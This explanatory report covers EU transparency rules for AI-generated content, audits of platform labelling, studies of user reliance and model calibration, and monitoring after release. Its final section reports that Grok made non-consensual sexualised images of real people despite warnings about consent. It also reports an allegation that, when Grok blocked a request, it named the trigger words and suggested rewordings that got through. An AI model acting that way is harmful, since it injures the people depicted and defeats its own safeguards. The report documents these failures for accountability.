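Signatories must also offer a detection tool for each kind of mark they use. It must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the tool is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always have free access. The provider must delete submitted content immediately after checking it and state whether the result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, the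 provider may temporarily limit the tool for detecting them to verified experts. Signatories do not have to offer software that looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

A photograph may be AI-generated even if a detector finds no mark in it. The mark may have been lost, or the generator may use marks that the detector cannot read. At present, someone checking a picture may have to try several companies' watermark detectors in turn. According to IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for the news industry, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable. They can use a common standard that sends each query to the right detector, or put a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use.

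Some companies have begun to share technology. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, says Google is working with OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others on marking, and promotes SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. If several large developers use the same watermark, one detector can find it in all their output, but anyone who learned to remove it from one company's pictures could probably remove it from the others'.

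The Code's section for deployers covers the design and placement of labels. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describe an optional EU icon in three variants. Deployers can use their own wording, but a common icon would save viewers from learning a different symbol for every newspaper and shop.

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, Midjourney and Adobe are not on the list. Signing commits a company to the measures but does not show that it has carried them out.

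Declining to sign the Code is not a violation. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods satisfy Article 50, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information.

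### Text that a person has reviewed

Public-interest text generated by AI is exempt from labelling if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper must still label a realistic AI picture even if a journalist has checked it against the facts.

The European Commission sets a fairly demanding standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, ask another AI program to check the draft, or approve it without real engagement. If the marketing assistant who passed the terrace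 picture in four seconds had passed a health article as quickly, the agency could not have claimed the exemption.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for the publication. Under the guidelines, the publisher should make the identity and contact details of that person, organisation or post easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice or a newspaper's colophon. The law firm Bristows notes that, under the Code, deployers without existing editorial procedures should set up review before publication and designate who is responsible.

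The guidelines do not prescribe an internal record of each review, but a publisher that cannot show what its reviewer did will struggle to defend an unlabelled article. A useful record would contain the AI draft, the approved version, the reviewer's name, the facts she checked, the sources she checked them against, and the time of approval. A hash of the approved text would later show whether the published version differs.

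A text can lose the exemption if AI changes it after approval. Suppose a local newspaper has a language model draft a report on a council meeting. The draft states that the council voted to close a bridge for eight months at a cost of €4.2 million. A journalist checks the minutes, corrects the cost to €2.4 million, adds that a residents' group has appealed, and approves the article. The newspaper's website names the editor-in-chief and gives her address. The article needs no label, although AI wrote most of it. An hour later, the publishing software uses AI to cut the article to 80 words for the newspaper's app, and the short version omits the appeal.

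| What the newspaper publishes | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| The article as the journalist approved it | No |
| The same article after software has corrected two spelling mistakes | No |
| The 80-word version that omits the appeal | Yes |
| The 80-word version after another AI program has compared it with the article | Yes, because automated review does not count |
| The 80-word version after the journalist has checked it and restored the appeal | No |
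| A realistic AI picture of the closed bridge beside the article | Yes, whoever has checked it |
| The article read aloud in an AI copy of a presenter's voice | Yes for the audio, although the written article is exempt |

Under the guidelines, any substantive AI change after approval ends the exemption, even if the new version is accurate. The newspaper's simplest safeguard is to have its software hold back any version that AI has altered until someone approves it again. The software can let spelling corrections through, but the program that made a change should not decide whether that change is substantive.

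The provider's duty to mark is separate, so the model's watermark may remain in the approved article if the journalist made few changes. A reader who detects it can tell that AI helped to write the article, but not whether the newspaper broke the law.

The exemption gives publishers a reason to have somebody check AI text, which may protect readers better than a label on an unchecked article. However, readers can't see whether anyone did the review. The guidelines set no minimum review time and require no test of how many errors reviewers catch, although people often miss a machine's mistakes. A complaint about an unlabelled article will probably depend on the publisher's records of the review, and publishers that review carelessly have little reason to keep them.

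### What platforms label

Few viewers will submit a video to a detection tool while scrolling on their phones, so a mark helps them mainly when the platform reads it and shows a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

The researchers searched each platform for 15 words related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". They found 10,722 public posts. They randomly sampled 125 posts from each platform, 500 in total, and three of the researchers coded them using criteria from the Commission's guidelines. At least two people coded each post, with moderate to substantial agreement, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

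The study identified 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 found through searches on public risks, 14 (33%) carried a label from the platform's own system, including labels that creators added with the platform's tools. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 47%. Deepfakes found with the AI-related words had labels much more often, perhaps because a creator who writes "madewithai" is also willing to declare the use of AI. Among the deepfakes with view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

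The researchers classified a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they cannot know how many deepfakes they missed. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label. The true share of generated posts with labels is lower than 33% if platforms also tend to miss the most convincing fakes, but it may be higher if platforms detect marks that people cannot see. The sample also leaves out posts that platforms had already removed.

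In a separate experiment on 21 September, the researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten generators and posted them from a new account. They made 59 uploads, since not every platform received every file. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of them, or 61%: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Two files from the generator Luma had only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, so missing marks explain only a small part of the failure. TikTok and YouTube, for example, failed to label OpenAI's files, although these contained signed metadata and a watermark.

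The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect generally survived. This result supports the Code's requirement of two layers, at least for ordinary sharing. The experiment did not test how well watermarks withstand deliberate removal.

The results are better than those of an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. In that test, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different generators, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Neither test measures compliance with Article 50. Many of the posts in the new audit date from before August 2026, and the grace period was still running when the researchers tested the generators.

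Platforms that only host the content have no labelling duty under Article 50. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way very large platforms can reduce the risks they create, but does not require them to use it. The audit found that Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, where a viewer must tap to see them. They could easily improve this by showing every label on the picture itself, as TikTok and X do.

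### Rules in China and California

China and California give platforms more direct duties. China's *Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require companies that generate content to put visible labels on material that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one, or when other signs suggest the content is AI-generated. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it, including private individuals, whom the EU exempts.

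California's AI Transparency Act covers generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to show users the origin information in files and forbids them to knowingly remove it. This kind of rule addresses the loss of signals that the audit found in the EU. A company that operates in all three places could mark its output once, with metadata and a watermark, but would need different rules for visible labels.

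### Can every use comply?

One objection to Article 50 is that some providers cannot comply with it. The Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and IPTC agrees with the drafters of the Code that no existing technique meets all four requirements. A 20-word chatbot answer is too short to carry a dependable watermark, as the green-token calculation shows. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually delete the code that adds the mark. An AI voice on a phone call has no file to hold metadata.

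The objection is weaker against the full sentence in the Act, which requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible" and takes into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider does not have to use a method that doesn't exist. The European Commission adds that feasibility is an objective test, so a small company cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse if a suitable technique is available to buy. It can still argue that the cost outweighs the benefit.

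The guidelines also exclude some of the hardest cases, including source code, messages between machines, some technical material that stays inside a company, and very short outputs such as single words and image captions. The Act lists no such exclusions. They depend on the Commission's interpretation of the law's purpose, which a court could reject. The legal risk seems small for source code, which rarely deceives anyone about a person or event, but greater for short text, since a fabricated one-line quotation can do a lot of harm.

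Providers of open-weight models can comply, but doing so may achieve little. They can mark the model's output and, as the Code asks, warn users in the documentation against removing metadata marks, but they cannot stop someone from running an altered copy that adds no marks. Article 50 will therefore probably work better for advertisements from honest businesses than for material from people who intend to deceive.

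The guidelines allow a provider to leave real-time content unmarked if marking is not feasible, people know that they are dealing with AI, and nobody records or stores the result. The investment firm's talking avatar answers customers live, but the firm needs to record its voice to trace misquoted fees. Once the firm keeps such a recording, it can no longer rely on the exception, so it should ask its voice supplier for watermarked speech.

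## Helping users judge when to rely on an output

People can learn from a label that AI made a picture or recording, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. Anyone who asks a multimodal system a question faces the same decision, usually with no reviewer to help. Design can make this decision easier, but poor design can make people more confident without making them right more often.

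Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness and reliance, which people often confuse with it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and the way an organisation uses it, such as how often its answers are right on a given kind of task. Trust is a user's perception of that trustworthiness. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer or handing over part of a task. A radiologist may trust a head-scan tool and still read every scan, because a missed bleed can kill. Late in a night shift, she may also accept a draft from a tool she hardly trusts.

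The usual design aim in this field, from Lee and See's article *Trust in Automation* (2004), is that people rely on a machine where it is capable and not where it isn't. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. More trust is a poor substitute for it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which people relied more on systems that seemed human. If the investment firm gives its avatar a warmer voice, customers may believe the fees it quotes more readily, even though it misquotes them just as often. A survey of customers' trust would still show an improvement.

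Two shares measure how far users are from the aim:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong answers that a user accepts. If 1% of the system's answers are wrong and a user accepts every answer, 1% of her decisions are mistakes, but her over-reliance is 100%.

### One thousand video summaries

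Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 videos of damaged cars, and a multimodal system summarizes each one for a claims handler. 100 of the summaries contain an important error, such as naming the wrong door as dented. When the handler checks summaries against their videos, she catches 80% of the errors and, for simplicity, never rejects a correct summary. The system marks 300 summaries as uncertain, including 70 of the 100 with errors.

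| What the handler does | Wrong summaries accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks none and accepts all | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Checks all 1,000 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Checks the 300 marked uncertain | 44 | 44% | 0% |
| Checks 300 chosen at random | 76 | 76% | 0% |
| Rejects the 300 marked uncertain without checking | 30 | 30% | 26% |
| Rejects all 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

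If she checks only the marked summaries, she catches 56 of their 70 errors and misses 14. The summaries she never opens contain another 30 errors, so 44 get through. Checking the marked summaries takes 15 hours at three minutes each, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. She spends about 16 minutes per error caught in the marked summaries and would spend almost 90 minutes per error caught in the rest. Whether the extra 35 hours are worthwhile depends on the cost of paying for the wrong door, which neither measure includes.

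The marks are useful only because errors are concentrated in the marked summaries. Checking the same number of summaries at random would miss 76 errors, so if a system marked its outputs badly, the handler would spend 15 hours for little benefit.

### Trusting an answer and still checking it

Chiatti and colleagues studied how people's trust in an AI relates to their willingness to delegate a task to it. They recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano and showed each of them seven short videos of everyday activities. After each video, participants answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after someone held a blanket. They then saw an answer that appeared to come from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video in future, use it and verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

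In the 392 trials, participants chose to verify in 58.7%, rejected help in 29.1% and delegated fully in about 12%. When they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they still chose to verify or reject help in 79% of cases. They delegated fully at a low rating only three times.

Trust predicted how much participants delegated. When a participant's trust rating rose one point above their own average, the odds of a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, with a 95% interval from 7 to 31. For someone who would otherwise delegate fully 10% of the time, that would mean doing so about 62% of the time. Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether this was because participants had learned the task, grown comfortable with the AI or become tired.

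Half of the participants saw the answer together with an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video. All 28 explored the graph, and 16 changed or deleted something in it. People who saw the graph were more willing to delegate, but their trust did not match their delegation choices any better. The estimates are very uncertain because the graph groups were small and uneven and the researchers did not assign people purely at random.

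The study's idea of a match between trust and delegation also differs from appropriate reliance. It counts high trust with verification as a mismatch, but a claims handler who trusts the system and checks the uncertain summaries is behaving sensibly. A more useful result for designers is that participants in groups with planted errors were less willing to delegate, as they should have been, but only 13 people were in those groups.

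The participants were all engineering or computing students, and they were only saying what they would do in a future task, so verifying took none of their time and they risked no money by skipping it. People who say they would check a video summary may not do so when forty are waiting, so 58.7% probably overestimates how often even this group would verify at work.

### What labels do to belief

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labeling AI-generated images helps people judge news. The study showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts, each with a caption and a picture. Half of the claims were true and half of the pictures were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and a third saw some labels that were wrong.

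Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated by AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with genuine photographs. They apparently took the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only where the picture came from.

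To find out whether people had become better judges or only more suspicious, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 2.1. Someone who accepts 70% and 5% is far more suspicious but has almost the same d′, 2.2. In the experiment, average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers had to write true captions for some AI pictures originally posted with false ones, because they could not find enough real posts that paired AI pictures with true captions.

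When some items are labelled, people find the unlabelled ones more credible. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews earlier work on warnings, the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It is a serious problem on social networks, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms label only about a third of deepfakes in searches on public risks. Suppose 20 of 100 realistic videos are deepfakes. If a platform labels 33% of them and no genuine videos, about 13 of the 93 unlabelled videos are still fake. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate that a video is fake only from 20% to about 14%.

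People's impressions are a poor substitute for labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to attribute pictures they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. Respondents who looked for defects such as odd hands or garbled text showed this tendency just as strongly, but the test had excluded AI pictures with obvious defects.

Labeling text as AI-generated appears to have a modest effect on readers. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults, chosen at random from postal addresses. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, as if about one reader in six had moved down one step. It also reduced interest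 in the policy, but the researchers detected no effect on support for it or on general worry about misinformation. They collected the data in mid-2024, when about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

Warnings can fail even when people believe them. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional council official admitting to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 87% of the people who saw it without a warning judged him guilty because of the video. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced this to 63%, and a specific warning that this video was a deepfake reduced it to 47%. In a control group that saw a version with the confession obscured by noise, the figure was 10%. Of the 47 people who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake,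 21 still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

Each group had between 34 and 48 people, but a third experiment with a different story and newer technology gave similar results. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of the fictional story they had to judge, so the result would overstate the effect on judgements of real people. In two further experiments, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* again found that a specific warning only partly reduced judgements of guilt. A label is therefore weak protection for a real person accused of a crime in a video, and a platform has good reason to remove the video.

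Warnings can also cast doubt on genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a real recording of the same confession, the share of people who judged the official guilty because of the recording fell from 90% to 66%. The general reminder also made people less sure of his guilt when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings because they encourage distrust of all video.

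### Trust in people who disclose

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined this effect in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to a University of Arizona news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). The article reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the output, did not prevent the fall. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

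People who think well of AI, or are confident that it is accurate, reduced their trust less than others did, according to the summary of this research in *LLM or Human?* (2026). The review also describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its author had used AI, but thought less of the qualifications and effort of authors who had.

The amount of detail in an AI disclosure also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line notice or a detailed notice. The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, said that journalists had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed notice. However, readers asked to see an article's source more often with either notice than with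 none, and most often with the detailed one. About two thirds preferred the detailed notice, and most of the others wanted one line with more information available on request.

The result for the one-line notice seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's, but a study of 40 people can easily miss a small loss of trust. The increase in source-checking is encouraging for appropriate reliance. But checking meant only revealing the original news organisation's name and headline, and the study did not measure whether readers became better at spotting errors.

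One line with a link to the details seems reasonable for the newspaper that reports on the council's bridge. Most readers in the study preferred to see the details in full, but a link keeps them available, and the short notice may avoid some of the loss of trust that disclosure causes. That loss is also why voluntary disclosure is unreliable. A designer who expects clients to trust her 20% less if she discloses has a reason to keep quiet, and the greater loss of trust from being exposed deters her only if she thinks someone will find out. A legal duty to label removes some of that choice, at least for deepfakes.

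### Showing uncertainty

A developer can help users more directly by changing how a system presents its answers. Marking uncertain outputs, as in the insurer's case, works only if the system's confidence is related to its accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

Models that interpret images often fail this test. VL-Calibration, a training method meant to improve them, makes a model rate its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most of the confident wrong answers it examined came from visual hallucination, in which the model reports something that isn't in the picture. In the insurer's case, such errors would tend to be among the 700 unmarked summaries.

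*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) raises a further doubt about models' stated confidence. The researchers varied a model's written account of what it had seen and how it had reasoned, then compared the confidence it stated each time. Its confidence in what it had seen hardly changed in about 64–73% of comparisons, and in 70–79% after VL-Calibration training, so the training had not connected the model's stated confidence to its account of the picture.

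Confidence tracks accuracy better in some models. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared the two in Qwen and InternVL. Qwen's confidence was consistently higher when its answers were right, while InternVL's pattern changed with the type of input. A developer should therefore test the marks on its own task before showing them to anyone. The insurer could have someone carefully check 200 marked and 200 unmarked summaries. If about 23% of the marked ones and 4% of the unmarked ones are wrong, as in the example, the marks are worth showing.

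Users may still misread the marks. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a study in which people trusted a system more when it expressed medium uncertainty, perhaps because it seemed honest. It also notes that people prefer answers that sound certain, and that training on such preferences contributes to overconfidence. An instruction such as "check which door is damaged" may help the claims handler more than "confidence: 62%", because it directs her to the relevant part of the video.

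### Showing sources and image regions

Showing users the evidence for an answer is useful when they can check that evidence themselves, but some cannot. A blind person who photographs a food package to learn its expiry date has only the system's answer and explanation. The explanation can mislead them, because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, developed two scores for such explanations. Software breaks the explanation into details and has a second model check each one against the picture:

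visual fidelity = details confirmed in the picture ÷ details checked

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all possible answers

In one of their examples, a model says that a photograph taken in the afternoon shows noon. Its explanation mentions a clock without reading the time and claims that the shadows show the sun at its highest point. The checking model confirms only half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation fits "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", so contrastiveness is 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, and this low result is a useful warning to someone who cannot see the picture.

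He and colleagues then asked people to judge, without seeing the pictures, whether a model's answers were right. Showing them the combined score with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Describing the explanation's quality in words worked better than showing numbers.

This is the best evidence for any of the design choices considered here, because the researchers measured whether people believed the right answers. However, the scores worked much less well on photographs that blind people had taken themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models tested, wrong answers about these photographs scored slightly higher on average than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. The scores would therefore have been least useful to blind people, who need them most.

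Users who can see the picture or open the source need to reach the relevant part quickly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so a list of sources at the end of a summary may increase trust without leading anyone to open them. The insurer could instead link each statement to the second of the video that supports it, so that the handler can check the dent in a few seconds. Highlighting the relevant region of a still image would do the same. Neither He and colleagues nor Chiatti and colleagues tested highlighted regions or links of this kind, and the graph in the Milan study suggests that people may delegate more simply because they see something to inspect.

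### Asking users to check first

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this as anchoring bias. A developer can ask users for their judgement first, as some services do with professional reviewers. The claims handler could mark the damaged door on a diagram before the summary appears. If her mark and the summary differ, the software prompts her to look again.

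Chiatti and colleagues had every participant answer the question about the video before seeing the AI's answer. This may have contributed to the high share who wanted to verify, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. The evidence for having people answer first comes mainly from experiments on other kinds of decision.

General reminders are weaker than a question about a particular fact, asked when the user needs it, because the question gives her something specific to check. Höltervennhoff and colleagues considered whether the mere presence of labels might lead people to think harder about every post, but found no sign of it. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably also does little.

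Checking first takes time, and a summary loses much of its benefit if the user has to watch the whole video. People also tend to prefer systems that agree with them and interrupt less, according to Mitchell and colleagues, so a developer that measures only satisfaction will be tempted to remove the question. Frequent questions would lead to approval fatigue. The insurer could ask for a first judgement only on large claims and on summaries marked as uncertain, where the handler is most likely to find an error.

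### Making correction easy

The definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance assume that a user accepts or rejects an output as a whole. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its similar definition of appropriate trust leaves out tasks that a person and an AI do together. But a summary may have nine correct statements and one wrong one. If the handler can change "left door" to "right door" with two clicks, she can keep the rest. If she has to discard the summary and write a new one, she has a reason to overlook the mistake.

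The evidence that correction tools improve reliance is weak. In the Milan study, 16 people edited the graph, which shows that users will use such a tool but not that they corrected the right things. Some of them edited a graph that was already correct, because the researchers had given part of the group accurate data presented as the AI's. An editing tool may also make people feel in control and therefore less careful with the parts they don't edit.

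A developer can test a correction tool, or any of these measures, before release. It could give two groups of claims handlers the same 100 summaries, 20 of them wrong, and give only one group the tool. Suppose the group without the tool accepts 9 of the wrong summaries on average and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones. If the group with the tool accepts only 5 wrong summaries without correcting them, and still rejects or introduces errors into only 4 right ones, the tool has reduced over-reliance from 45% to 25% without increasing under-reliance. If that group instead rejects or introduces errors into 20 right ones, under-reliance rises from 5% to 25%, and the insurer loses sixteen more right summaries while accepting four fewer wrong ones.

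## Monitoring, correction and redress after release

The insurer's test with 100 summaries can reveal a fault that affects one summary in ten, but it would almost certainly miss one that affects one in 5,000. Rare faults usually show up only after release, when the system handles far more requests than any test contains. The organisation then needs a way to find them, someone with the power to stop them, and a remedy for the people they harm.

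### What a random sample can find

In the example of the image service that produces 100,000 images a day, the filter misses 20 harmful images, which reach users among 97,824 unflagged ones. Suppose staff look at a random 1,000 of the unflagged images each day. Each harmful image has about a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 97,824)²⁰ ≈ 19%

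To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful image, staff would need to look at about 13,600 images. At one minute each, that takes 227 hours, six times as long as the service spends on flagged images. These figures also assume that staff recognise every harmful image they see. If they recognise 85%, the chance of finding one in a sample of 1,000 falls to 16%.

Finding no harmful images in such a sample is weak evidence of safety. Even if 290 harmful images went out that day, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. If the service releases 20 harmful images a day, daily samples have a 95% chance of catching at least one within 15 days, but by then the service has released 300.

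The Center for Countering Digital Hate could estimate the number of sexualised Grok images from a random sample of 20,000 because almost two thirds of all the images were sexualised. If sexualised images had been as rare as the images the image service missed, the sample would have contained about four of them.

Staff can find more harmful images by sampling where they expect them. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged images began with an uploaded photograph of a person, and these include 12 of the 20 harmful ones. A random 1,000 from this group would contain at least one harmful image 93% of the time, for the same amount of work. But staff would never see the eight harmful images outside the group, and their guess about where the risk lies may be wrong. They could instead review 800 images from the risky group, which still gives an 88% chance of finding a harmful one, and 200 from the rest. Those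 200 would probably include an example of any unsuspected fault that affects at least 1.5% of the other images.

Complaints can concern any output, but they arrive late and unevenly, and a service that receives none may still have victims. A man who asks for a fake nude of a colleague will not report it, and she may never see it. Many of Grok's victims could find their pictures because Grok posted them publicly, but pictures made in a private chat would have stayed hidden.

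Outsiders can also search for particular material. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026) reports that The New York Times found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images that users had posted on X between January and June. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children. These searches can establish a minimum number of cases but not a rate, because X restricts access to its full data.

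### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose a woman tells the image service that someone has used it to make a sexual picture from her holiday photograph. A workable procedure would be:

1. The complaints desk gives her a case number and asks where she saw the picture. She doesn't need an account to complain.
2. The manager on duty confirms the problem and decides whether to restrict the feature.
3. Staff suspend the automatic deletion of log entries for the case and save the model version, the request, the filter scores and the reviewer's decision.
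4. They remove the picture, use its fingerprint to look for copies, and search the log for similar requests.
5. Engineers correct the fault and retest with the original request, several rewordings, and every app, website and account through which people can reach the model.
6. The service tells the woman what it found, makes any reports the law requires, and adds the request to its regular tests.

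Suspected images of child sexual abuse need separate handling, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Staff should not copy them into an ordinary case file.

The organisation should decide before release who may switch a feature off. The manager on duty at night needs the authority to do so without asking anyone, because delay can seriously harm victims. MLT Aikins' *What the OPC's Grok decision means for your organization* (2026), a Canadian law firm's summary of an official investigation, reports that Grok was at one point generating over 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour. Switching the feature back on should be harder, requiring a successful retest and approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the feature's use.

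A smaller restriction is often enough. For example, the service could stop edits to photographs of people but continue to make pictures of hotels. A deployer such as the travel agency may have no option except to stop using the generator entirely, so it needs a supplier who answers urgent complaints at weekends.

### What xAI changed after January 2026

In the second week of January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced a broader restriction that also covered subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes its promise to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, xAI also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing, but only "where it's illegal".

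The mass public posting stopped, but Grok continued to make the pictures elsewhere. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person shown had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable.

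The share fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance, and Reuters could not establish whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. The reporters chose requests that a safe system should refuse, so their figures do not measure how often ordinary users received such pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the same or almost the same requests, so the failure was avoidable with the technology of the time.

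Later tests found further gaps. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that on 9 March Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, could still use Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video. xAI had said that its measures applied to Grok on X and on grok.com, but it was less clear whether they applied to the separate app. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Blocking new requests does not remove pictures the system has already made, so a repair has to include a search for old outputs.

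Virginia's investigators ran the latest test shortly before the state sued in November. They allege that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs of real people without asking about consent, and that when it blocked a request, it listed the words that had triggered the filter and wrote alternatives that worked, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The report does not say how many requests they tried, so the test is evidence that the safeguards could fail, but not of how often they did. It also suggests keeping trigger words out of refusal messages as a simple precaution.

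The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* reports X's claim that it blocked and reported 780,000 users in a single month. X also says it sent 1.3 million reports of images to the American centre for missing and exploited children during the year, leading to 543 arrests. These figures cover child abuse material across X, not only Grok's pictures, and outsiders cannot check them.

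The number of reports a company files does not show how useful they are to police. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes Oregon's complaint, which alleges that fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 reports from xAI were initially usable because the others lacked information investigators needed. Monthly reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. More abuse, better detection or both could explain the increase.

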